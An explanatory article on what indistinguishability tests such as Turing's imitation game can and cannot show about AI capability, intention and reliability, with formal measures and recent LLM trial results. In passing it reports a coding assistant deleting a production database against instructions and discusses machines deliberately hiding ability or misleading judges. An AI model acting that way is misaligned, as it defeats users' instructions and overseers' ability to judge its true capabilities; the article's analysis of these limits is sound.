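# Limits of indistinguishability tests as measures of AI capability, intention and reliability

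## The imitation game and the conclusions drawn from it

An indistinguishability test asks whether a judge can tell two things apart. The best-known example is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which most people now call the Turing test. In its familiar form, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and then has to say which is which. Judges used to find this easy, but it is often no longer easy when the machine is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises trials by Jones and Bergen in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when its prompt gave it a persona.

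If a judge questions a person and a machine and cannot tell which is the machine, the judge has presumably learned that the machine can keep up a conversation of the kind they had. One might also conclude that the machine thinks, that it could do a person's job, or that it means no harm. These conclusions need different support, and how much of it the game provides depends on the rules.

The following terms have fixed meanings throughout. The interrogator, or judge, is the person or program that must decide which party is which. A witness (Turing's own word) is a party under questioning, human or machine. The protocol is the set of rules that determines who judges, who or what the machine is compared with, how long the questioning lasts, what channel it uses, and what instructions are given.

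### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from the question "Can machines think?" but immediately replaced it with a game. He thought it absurd to settle the question by the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, aptly describes Turing as replacing a question about a disputed inner property with one about whether the interrogator's evidence permits a reliable distinction.

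In its first form, the game has no machine, only a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C. The players type their replies, ideally on a teleprinter, so that C cannot judge by their voices. If C asks about the length of X's hair, and X is the man, he can claim to have shingled hair with strands about nine inches long. Turing thought the woman's best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this does not help because the man can type the same thing.

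Then a machine takes A's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The machine thus has to mislead the interrogator about as often as a man does when he plays against a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, read the passage this way and ran both games. Most other experimenters have left out the first game and compared the machine with chance, or with a figure of 70 per cent that Turing offered only as a prediction.

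Turing left unclear whom the machine should imitate. In the opening pages, the machine takes the part of a man who poses as a woman. Later, Turing restates the question with a digital computer as A and "the part of B being taken by a man". Modern versions are closer to the restatement, since the machine poses as a human being and a person of either sex plays B.

C cannot see, touch or hear the witnesses, because Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Witnesses may brag about their charms or strength as much as they like, but C may not ask for a demonstration. C may ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a sum and a request for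 a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines ("I never could write poetry").

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error. Later, answering the objection that a machine would give itself away by its accuracy, he says that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes". The interrogator therefore can't tell from a wrong sum whether the witness is bad at arithmetic or is good at it and hiding the fact.

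### The jury version of 1952

The mathematician Max Newman, Turing, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed a different version of the game on BBC radio in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). In this version, a jury questions one hidden party at a time, sometimes a man and sometimes a machine pretending to be one. The machine passes if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts on machines. The jurors may ask anything, and may even accuse the witness, as a barrister would, of only pretending to be a man. The machine may use tricks, such as pausing before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Turing proposed calling a machine that passed a "Grade A" machine, to leave open whether it thinks.

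He also saw that jurors could answer "machine" every time, so he had each jury judge repeatedly, with real men among the witnesses. This precaution may not be enough. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who reprinted the script in *The Essential Turing* (2004), points to the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots that used the one-at-a-time format. In the January 2000 round, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In ten interviews from an experiment with Parry, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, judges made five errors, and in four of them they mistook a human for the computer. Copeland attributes this pattern to jurors' determination not to be fooled. In the three-party game, a suspicious judge cannot favour the answer "machine", because calling one witness the machine means calling the other human. The same program may therefore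 fail before a jury and pass in the three-party game.

### Capability, intention and reliability

People who say that a machine is "as good as a person" may be referring to any of several properties. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone prompts it properly and it is trying. *Intention* means the goals that guide its behavior across situations, including untested ones. *Reliability* is how rarely it fails over many uses and under changed conditions.

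Capability, intention and reliability can easily vary independently. Turing's machine that makes deliberate mistakes can add, but its goal in the game keeps it from showing this. Someone who saw only the transcript would underrate its arithmetic and would not know whether it would add correctly for an accountant who needed the right total.

A more familiar complaint is that capable systems can be unreliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They divide reliability into consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches the actual success rate) and safety (limited damage when failures occur). They hold that all four are independent of raw capability.

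One of their measures, consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at every task has a *p* of 0.5 for each task, so its consistency is 0. An agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest has a *p* of 1 or 0 for each task, so its consistency is 1. Both agents have an average score of 50 per cent. The first can do more of the tasks at least some of the time, but the second is easier to plan around because a user can predict which tasks it will complete.

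### The linking premise

People usually infer a property of the machine directly from the judge's failure to tell it from the human. The full argument has three steps, in which A is the machine, B is the human and F is the property.

1. This judge cannot tell A from B under this protocol.
2. B has property F.
3. Any difference in F would have shown itself to this judge under this protocol.

Therefore A has F.

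B does not have to be a person in this form of argument. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) applies Turing's criterion of indistinguishability to any two agents.

The argument is valid. If A lacked F, then A and B would differ in F. The judge would have noticed this difference, by the third step, and so could have told A and B apart, which contradicts the first step. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject one of the steps.

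The second step depends on who plays B. The witness in Turing's sample dialogue could not write poetry, so a machine that matches this witness does not show the judge whether it could write a sonnet.

Most of the problems arise in the third step, the *linking premise*, which people usually leave unstated. Whether it is true depends as much on the judge and the rules as on the machine. Giving the judge an hour instead of five minutes, or replacing a layman with a specialist, may change the premise from false to true even though A and B stay the same. The premise also has to be assessed separately for each property, because the same test can make it true for one and false for another.

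Turing's paper contains an example of this, although he used it for another purpose. A differential analyser is a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities, whereas a digital computer moves in separate steps. Suppose an interrogator asks each machine to type the value of π. The analyser's answer will be slightly off. The computer can imitate this by picking at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Turing concluded that the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two apart. Let F be the ability to give π to within a few hundredths. The linking premise is then quite safe, since a machine without that ability would soon have typed something like 3.4. If F is instead the property of working continuously, the analyser has it and the computer lacks it, but their typed answers do not reveal this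 difference.

Turing designed the channel to hide differences in strength and good looks, which makes the linking premise false for those traits. He needed the premise to be true for thinking, and he gave a reason to believe it. He observed that the game without player B is already used as the *viva voce*, the oral examination that reveals whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a machine that only played back a recording of someone reading a sonnet would soon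 fail. This is a fair argument for the linking premise where F is an understanding of the poem, but it holds only as far as the judge asks such questions rather than making a few minutes of small talk.

The premise would be easier to accept for a behaviourist, who holds that behaviour settles every fact about the mind. On that view, two things that behave identically cannot differ in their thinking, though the protocol would still have to sample enough of their behaviour. Turing did not rely on behaviourism. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* finds "no textual basis" in the 1950 paper for a behaviourist reading, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot stresses in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he declined on the radio to define thinking at all. He therefore had to argue for the link between doing well in the game and thinking.

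The linking premise is much harder to defend for intention, as the rules of the game show. B is trying to help the judge and A is trying to mislead. Whenever the machine passes, the judge cannot tell them apart, so the premise is false for the property of trying to help in every game that a machine wins. A judge who concluded from the friendly tone of both witnesses that both were trying to help would be wrong about one of them. A test might still reveal a difference in goals, but the judge would need evidence that a witness with the opposite aim could not produce just as easily, and the woman's plea to be believed does not meet that standard.

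A short imitation game is a poor test of reliability because the judge will probably miss rare errors. Suppose a system gives a badly wrong answer once in a thousand replies, at random. A judge who sees twenty replies has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a bad one. Almost no judge, however alert, would see a difference between this machine and a person who never makes such errors. The twenty replies might still be ample evidence that the machine can write grammatical English.

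Two other kinds of evaluation now matter more than imitation games, and the linking premise matters to both. In *preference evaluation*, judges say which of two answers they prefer, and the evaluator ranks the systems by these votes. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly, instead of waiting for a difference to come up in conversation.

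## What "unable to tell apart" means

A claim that a judge cannot tell A from B is incomplete unless it specifies the judge, the protocol and the margin allowed around 50% accuracy. The margin is necessary because even a judge who guesses is unlikely to be right in exactly half of a long run of games.

Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, uses a guessing game to explain why the judge has to be part of the claim. Alice flips a fair coin, and Bob guesses the outcome while the coin is in the air. Its motion already determines how it will land, but Bob cannot measure the motion, so he is right half the time. Precise instruments don't help him if he has no time to work through the readings. If he connects them to a computer that can solve the equations of motion quickly enough, he may do much better with the same coin. Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to an observer's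 information and computing power. Indistinguishability likewise depends on the judge as well as on A and B.

### The judge's advantage

Suppose the judge faces either A or B, each with probability one half, and must say which it is. Let *q* be the probability that the judge answers "B" when the witness is B, and let *f* be the probability that the judge answers "B" when the witness is really A. The judge is right with probability *q* in the first case and 1 − *f* in the second, so the judge's overall accuracy is

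½*q* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*q* − *f*).

The *distinguishing advantage*, ½(*q* − *f*), is the amount by which a judge's accuracy exceeds one half. A judge who accepts the real B in 80 per cent of games (*q*) and the imitator in 70 per cent (*f*) has an accuracy of 55 per cent and an advantage of 0.05. A judge who answers "B" every time has an advantage of 0, however different A and B are.

Conventions differ between papers. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the gap *q* − *f* itself, which is twice the advantage in accuracy, and ignore its sign. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* takes the sign into account, because it counts any accuracy up to ½ plus the margin as a pass. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time and their advantage was −0.23. If the sign counts, the machine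 passes. If it doesn't, the result counts as separating the two witnesses fairly well but with the wrong labels, since reversing the judges' answers would have made them right 73 per cent of the time.

### The ideal judge

An advantage of 0.05 may mean that A and B are very similar or that the judge is poor. To rule out the second explanation, mathematicians imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each system is to produce each output. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures how well this judge can tell the systems apart.

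Turing's two calculating machines, a digital computer and a differential analyser, can serve as an example. Turing gave probabilities for the digital computer's answers when an interrogator asks for π, but not for the analyser's, so the analyser's figures here are invented.

| Typed answer | Computer | Analyser | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
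| 3.14 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 | +0.01 |

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any one set of outputs. Here the difference is largest for the set containing 3.14 and 3.16, to which the computer gives a total probability of 0.61 and the analyser 0.55, so TV is 0.06. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) lists two other formulas that always give the same number. One is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each output, here half of 0.12. The other is 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller probability for each output, here 0.94.

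The ideal judge's accuracy follows in a few lines. Write *P*(*S*) for the probability that the computer's answer falls in a set *S*, and *Q*(*S*) for the analyser's. Any fixed rule for judging one answer comes down to choosing a set *S* of answers to which the judge will respond "computer". With equal odds, the judge is right with probability

½*P*(*S*) + ½(1 − *Q*(*S*)) = ½ + ½(*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)).

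The ideal judge chooses the *S* that makes *P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*) as large as possible, and this largest gap is TV by definition. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ + TV/2, or 53 per cent for the two calculating machines. A judge who decides some answers by tossing a coin is mixing several such rules, so cannot beat the best of them. *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) gives the same optimal rule, which is to name whichever source was more likely to produce what the judge saw.

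The formula applies to a single output, which can be any length. Suppose one coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent. For a single flip, TV is 0.10 and the ideal judge identifies the coin correctly 55 per cent of the time. If the judge sees a hundred flips of the same coin and goes by the majority, accuracy rises to about 84 per cent. A TV figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to a reply, a conversation or a month of work.

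TV also depends on the questions. Two witnesses may have a TV of 0 on small talk and close to 1 on organic chemistry. Even an ideal judge, who makes perfect use of the transcript, can't tell the witnesses apart unless the questions bring out a difference.

### What a true match guarantees

A small TV is useful because it also limits every other difference in the outputs. Let *s* be any score between 0 and 1 computed from an output, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The difference between the two systems' average scores is the sum, over all outputs *x*, of *s*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)).

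Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the positive differences must balance the negative ones, and each group adds up to TV in size. The first system's average score exceeds the second's by the most when every output with a positive difference scores 1 and every other output scores 0. That gap is exactly TV. The same argument with the systems swapped gives the limit in the other direction.

If an ideal judge is right 55 per cent of the time, then ½ + TV/2 = 0.55, so TV is 0.10. If people answer 80 per cent of the questions correctly under this protocol, the machine answers between 70 and 90 per cent correctly. The same limit applies to politeness, grammar, harmful advice and anything else that one can score from the transcript. For a score with a wider range, the limit grows in proportion. If an answer can cost its user anything from nothing to a million dollars, the average costs may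 differ by up to 100,000 dollars. A machine that matches people this closely could still give a dangerous answer one time in ten where a person never would.

An ordinary judge's accuracy of 55 per cent does not establish such a limit. No judge can beat the ideal one, so this accuracy shows only that TV is *at least* 0.10, and it could be as high as 1. Suppose a doctor and a machine write letters to patients, and the doctor always states the correct dose while the machine always states ten times that dose. Judges who know no pharmacology and go by the tone of the letters might well identify the writer correctly only 55 per cent of the time, but a pharmacist would do so every time. The lay judges' accuracy is therefore compatible with a difference of 100 percentage points in the share of correct doses.

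This can happen even when the judges are careful. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. If it turns 1,000 random bits into 2,000, it can produce at most 2^1000 of the 2^2000 possible strings. An ideal judge would check whether a string is among them, and a truly random string would pass with probability at most 1 in 2^1000. TV is therefore almost exactly 1. Yet if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as cryptographers generally assume, there are generators whose output no feasible procedure can tell from random bits. Goldreich notes that the converse also holds.

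### Judges with limited powers

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible conversations, so every real test uses limited judges. Evaluators can still get a guarantee from such a test if they specify the judges' limits.

Suppose *q* and *f* differ by at most ε for every judge in a class, such as all programs below a certain size. Then for any yes-or-no property that some judge in the class could check, the shares of A's and B's outputs with that property also differ by at most ε. For example, if a judge answers "B" exactly when the spelling is correct, its *q* is the share of B's outputs with correct spelling and its *f* is A's share. This reasoning gives no bound for properties that no judge in the class could check.

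The claim must hold for every judge in the class. If a hundred lay judges make small talk and fail to tell the difference, the experimenter has learned only how those judges did with small talk. Other lay judges might have set an arithmetic problem or asked about a poem. To draw a conclusion about the whole class, the experimenter needs a proof or a thorough search for the best judge in it.

Goldreich explains why a match for limited judges can still be all that a user needs. He holds that the output of a good pseudorandom generator is safe to use in any efficient application. If a program ran noticeably worse on the generator's bits than on truly random ones, someone could use that program as a judge by running it on the unknown bits and seeing how well it did. By assumption no feasible judge can tell the two apart, so no feasible program runs noticeably worse on the generator's bits. This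 is about the best case for the linking premise, because the intended use is itself among the judges. The argument rarely applies to a chat of a few minutes, because a company that employs a machine for a year puts it through a much longer and harder test than the interrogator did.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, apply the theory to language models. They treat common evaluations, such as checks for correctness or factual accuracy, as judges that look for a property of the training text. Their theorem is about recurrent neural networks (an older design than the one behind most chatbots) that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose that training finds the lowest prediction error possible for a network's size, and that a slightly larger network would do hardly any better. Then no judge below a chosen size that examines *k*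 generated tokens at a time can tell the network's continuations from real ones by more than a chosen margin. If some judge could, a slightly larger network could use its verdicts to make better predictions, which would contradict the assumption that extra size hardly helps. The guarantee does not cover contradictions between passages more than *k* tokens apart in the model's output.

Limited judges can sometimes check answers that they could not produce. Cao and Vempala give the example of a logic puzzle whose solution is very hard to find but easy to verify. A limited judge may therefore be good enough to test some advanced abilities, but it will be no use for those that are as hard to check as they are to exercise.

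A perfect match can also be of little value, as weather forecasting shows. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60 per cent of the days with a 60 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other figure. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) describes this as an indistinguishability test. A judge sees each forecast with an outcome and has to say whether the outcome really happened or was drawn at random with the forecast probability. Suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every day passes perfectly, and so does one who knows the weather in advance and always says 0 or 100 per cent. The second forecaster is far more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

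### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues develop a theory of limited judges for programs that predict the probability of an outcome, such as a patient surviving five years. We can observe whether a patient survives but not the patient's probability of survival, so they compare two kinds of record. One pairs a patient's file with what actually happened. The other pairs it with an outcome drawn at random using the program's predicted probability, so a patient given a 0.7 probability of survival survives in 70 per cent of draws. The program satisfies *outcome indistinguishability*, for a given class of judges and a margin ε, if each judge's probability of accepting a record differs by at most ε between the two kinds.

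How hard it is to tell two things apart depends on what the judges may look at. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits the program with one of four levels of access. At the lowest level, the board sees only patient files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient. At the third, it can run the program on any patients, including ones outside the sample. At the highest, it can read the program's code.

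If the board sees only files, outcomes and predictions, a fairly small program can always pass. Its required size grows in proportion to the size of the judges and with 1/ε², however complicated the real causes of survival are. If the board can run the program on patients of its own choosing, the program may have to be far larger. Dwork and colleagues prove this assuming that a well-known counting problem about networks is as hard as it appears. They infer that auditors of risk scores, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query the program. The result applies to predictors rather than chatbots, but it gives a reason to trust Turing's interrogator, who chooses the questions, more than a reader of finished transcripts.

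A program that passes may still be wrong about every patient. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible judge can tell from the files which patients are in which group. A program that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 passes, although each of its predictions is off by 0.5. Dwork and colleagues say that it is possible to learn an incorrect model whose errors efficient inspection will not detect. A new blood test that separated the two groups would give judges the information they need to detect the errors.

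### Any agent as judge, imitator or target

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, by Mitropolsky and colleagues, defines the Generalized Turing Test, which uses a single judge instead of a class of judges. An agent is anything that exchanges messages in turns, and it may act at random. In the basic test of A against B, the judge is a copy of B. It talks to a hidden party, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or an instance of A instructed to imitate B. A passes at margin ε if the judge's accuracy is at most ½ + ε. Turing's game has roughly this form, since humans are both the judges and the target of the imitation.

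In the universal version, a third agent D may be the judge, so whether A passes for B depends on the choice of D. Mitropolsky and colleagues also define *statistical imitation*, which requires the outputs of A and B to be close in total variation distance after every possible distribution of preceding text. They concede that there is no good way to test for this, because there are infinitely many possible contexts. When an agent is the judge, it produces the contexts, and the experimenter only has to count how often it is right.

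A judge's success shows that A and B differ in some way, but a short proof in the paper shows that the difference may be trivial. Suppose that every copy of B has the same password in its configuration, and that B, as judge, asks for it. An A that has never met B cannot know the password, so B identifies it every time, even if A is B's equal in every other respect. But if A can question a copy of B before the test, it can ask for the password and repeat it to the judge. A then passes, with the judge's advantage at 0, after learning only one word.

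Passes do not always form a chain, since A can pass for B and B for C while A fails to pass for C. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out two gaps in the argument that A could imitate C by doing whatever B does. A has only shown that it can do what B does when B is asking the questions, and the two tests have different judges. Suppose that C, as judge, always sets a multiplication of nine-digit numbers. B can multiply and passes for C. But B, as judge, only talks about the weather, so A passes for B without being able to multiply. A then fails C's first question. In a trial with nine language models, just under 60 per cent of such chains held at a margin of zero.

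A single judge D makes matters easier, provided that D asks similar questions in both tests. Let D's margins be α for A against B and β for B against C, and let ζ be the probability that D questions the witness in the first test as it would in the second. Under some smaller assumptions about how the agents follow instructions, A then passes for C at a margin of

½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β.

With both margins at 0.05 and ζ at 0.99, this comes to about 0.106. With ζ at 0.5, it comes to 0.65, which is no restriction because an advantage cannot exceed 0.5. For the basic test, in which B and C are the judges, the paper's result requires B to instruct the witness to imitate C in some games and then question it as C would. Mitropolsky and colleagues do not claim that current models do this.

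TV behaves better, since the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. But small distances can still add up. If a developer compares each new version of a system only with the previous one and finds a TV of 0.05 every time, the first and eleventh versions may be as much as 0.5 apart.

### Same output, same distribution, same workings

People who say that two systems "behave the same" may mean that they gave the same output once, that they give every output with the same probability, or that they produce their outputs in the same way. A single matching output is weak evidence, because a recording can match a speaker for one sentence. Two systems with the same distribution have a TV of 0, and even the ideal judge can only guess which is which, but they may still work differently. One program might add two-digit numbers by carrying digits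 and another by looking up the answer in a table of stored sums. Their outputs are identical for two-digit numbers, but the table is useless for three-digit ones. Similarly, goals that affect what a system does only in situations outside the protocol don't affect the distribution that the judge samples.

Cao and Vempala describe a case in which two writers can produce the same documents but differ in what they can do. The documents are sentences that state a large number and then its two prime factors. One writer picks two primes at random, multiplies them and writes the sentence. The other is given the product and has to find the factors, which is easy for small numbers and generally believed to be infeasible for very large ones. A language model that writes from left to right is in the second writer's position, because it has to write the product before the factors. If someone found a fast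 way to factor and wrote such sentences about the same numbers, an ideal judge who read only the finished sentences could not tell this person from the writer who picks the primes first, but a judge who could choose the number to be factored could tell them apart with one question.

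## What counts as a pass

The argument from an imitation game starts from the claim that a judge cannot tell the machine from the person. An experimenter needs a number to decide when that claim is true, and Turing never plainly gave one. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that he didn't fix the length of a game or the number of games, and describes three scoring rules that people have since used. One takes 70 per cent from a forecast of Turing's, another uses the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and the third compares the machine with a man who pretends to be a woman. The same machine can pass by one rule and fail by another.

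### A forecast that became a pass mark

Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of being right after five minutes. He presented this as his own belief, and a few lines later he defended publishing conjectures as long as everyone knows they are conjectures.

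Seventy per cent would be a strange pass mark. An interrogator who is right that often has a distinguishing advantage of 0.20, and few people would say that such an interrogator cannot tell the witnesses apart. Proudfoot notes that Turing predicted in 1952 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass his unrestricted test. Unless he had changed his mind in the previous two years, he thought passing would be harder than what he had forecast for about the year 2000.

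The University of Reading nevertheless used the forecast as a pass mark in a contest it held at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. The five chatbots in the contest included Eugene Goostman, a program that plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Thirty judges each held five pairs of five-minute conversations, and in each pair they talked to a human and a machine at the same time. Goostman convinced ten of the thirty judges that it was human. The organisers stated in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time, and declared that a machine had passed for the first time.

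In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, computing professor Murray Shanahan objected that Turing never set a 30 per cent threshold and had only made a prediction for 2000. He added that Goostman would not be the first to pass by that rule, since the chatbot Parry fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972.

Fooling ten judges out of thirty is also weak evidence that Goostman's long-run rate had reached the 30 per cent in the forecast. A program that fools one judge in four on average would still fool ten or more out of thirty about 20 per cent of the time. At a contest in 2012, Goostman fooled 29 per cent of its judges, just below the Reading pass mark. The 2014 "milestone" was only four percentage points higher, and both samples were small.

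The character helped too. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that the boy's age makes it "perfectly reasonable" that he doesn't know everything. A judge who accepts the character will forgive ignorance and clumsy English, which would otherwise have given the program away. The linking premise is therefore false for general knowledge in this contest, whatever the pass mark.

### Why 50 per cent, and when

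Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, proposes a more principled rule, under which a machine passes if interrogators judge it to be human at least as often as they judge the human to be human. In the three-party game, the interrogator always calls exactly one witness human, so if the machine's win rate is *w*, the human's is 1 − *w*. The machine therefore passes if *w* is at least 50 per cent.

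A 50 per cent pass mark does not carry over to games in which the interrogator questions one witness at a time, because the rates at which interrogators accept the machine and real people as human can then vary separately. Giunti gives the example of interrogators who accept the machine as human in 50 per cent of its interviews and real people in 75 per cent of theirs. The machine would need to reach 75 per cent to pass. The claim that "half the judges thought it was human" therefore means little in a two-party test unless the experimenter also reports how often the same judges accepted real people.

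Giunti also measures how close a machine comes to passing by dividing its win rate by the rate it needs. The 30 per cent in Turing's forecast gives 30/50, or 0.6, which Giunti regards as acceptable though not optimal. He still thinks the claim that Goostman reached this level is unjustified.

### Five-minute games with students and online participants

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the trials in which GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

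The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed would not reveal it. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median length was eight messages over 4.2 minutes, so an interrogator typically sent a witness about four messages before choosing.

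GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this character and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the persona results show what a promising combination can do rather than what a typical chatbot does. The two weaker opponents were GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model given the short prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

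| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, online | Win rate, overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. They acknowledge that if the interrogators were bored and picked a window at random, every machine would win about half its games and pass. They included ELIZA to guard against this. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, far more often than guessing would explain, so most of them were paying attention. But this shows only that interrogators can usually spot a crude program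 in five minutes, and they might still miss a subtler difference.

GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the rule requires, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. LLaMA with the persona had a win rate significantly above 50 per cent only among the online participants. With the short prompt, both models had win rates significantly below 50 per cent among the students, and Jones and Bergen do not count them as robust passes.

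In a third study, Jones and Bergen tripled the time to fifteen minutes and let nobody finish early. 205 people from Prolific played 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMA 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. After Jones and Bergen corrected for testing several hypotheses, GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance.

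### Games without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues consider any fixed time limit a departure from Turing's instructions. They argue that a five-minute limit puts human players under pressure, that interrogators must divide the time between two witnesses, and that a machine can use up the time by writing long replies. They let interrogators play until they had made up their minds.

Temtsin and colleagues also controlled the setting more tightly. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, the interrogator sat in one room and the human witness or witnesses in another, while the experimenter watched by video. All players practised with the chat software beforehand. The interrogator gave the verdict by sticking notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on two laptops. Each of the 185 participants played only one game. They kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine game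 because Turing had wanted non-expert judges.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It fooled the interrogator in one of 37 games. Interrogators were right in the other 36, an accuracy of 97 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 88 to 100 per cent).

Temtsin and colleagues also ran 37 games in which a man posed as a woman. Interrogators correctly identified the woman in 16 of them, or 43 per cent, with an interval of 28 to 59 per cent. (One sentence in their results section swaps the scores for the two types of game, but the abstract and the statistical tables give them correctly.) The men therefore won 57 per cent of their games, so a machine would have to win about 57 per cent of its games to mislead interrogators "as often".

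This baseline is closest to Turing's wording, but it is an odd measure because it depends on how well a particular group of men can pose as women and how well a particular group of interrogators can detect the pretence. If the men were poor at it, the machine could pass more easily without being any better. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true figure for the men could be anywhere from about 41 to 72 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the man-woman result and chance, and they accept that some researchers may prefer a 50 per cent baseline because it saves running a second experiment. They still recommend the man-woman game because it is closer to what Turing had in mind.

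The choice of rule changes several verdicts. The table below uses raw win rates, does not account for sampling error, and applies the New Zealand baseline to games that other people played elsewhere.

| Machine | Win rate | Forecast (30%) | Chance (50%) | Man-woman game (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | pass | pass | pass |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 59% | pass | pass | pass |
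| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona, 5 minutes | 56% | pass | pass | fail |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 36% | pass | fail | fail |
| Eugene Goostman | 33% | pass | fail | fail |
| ELIZA | 23% | fail | fail | fail |
| GPT-4-Turbo, no time limit | 3% | fail | fail | fail |

The choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's 3 per cent and GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the positive results in other studies, and they call it premature to claim that language models have passed. Their own interrogators took longer than five minutes, averaging about 14 minutes in the machine game and 24 in the man-woman game.

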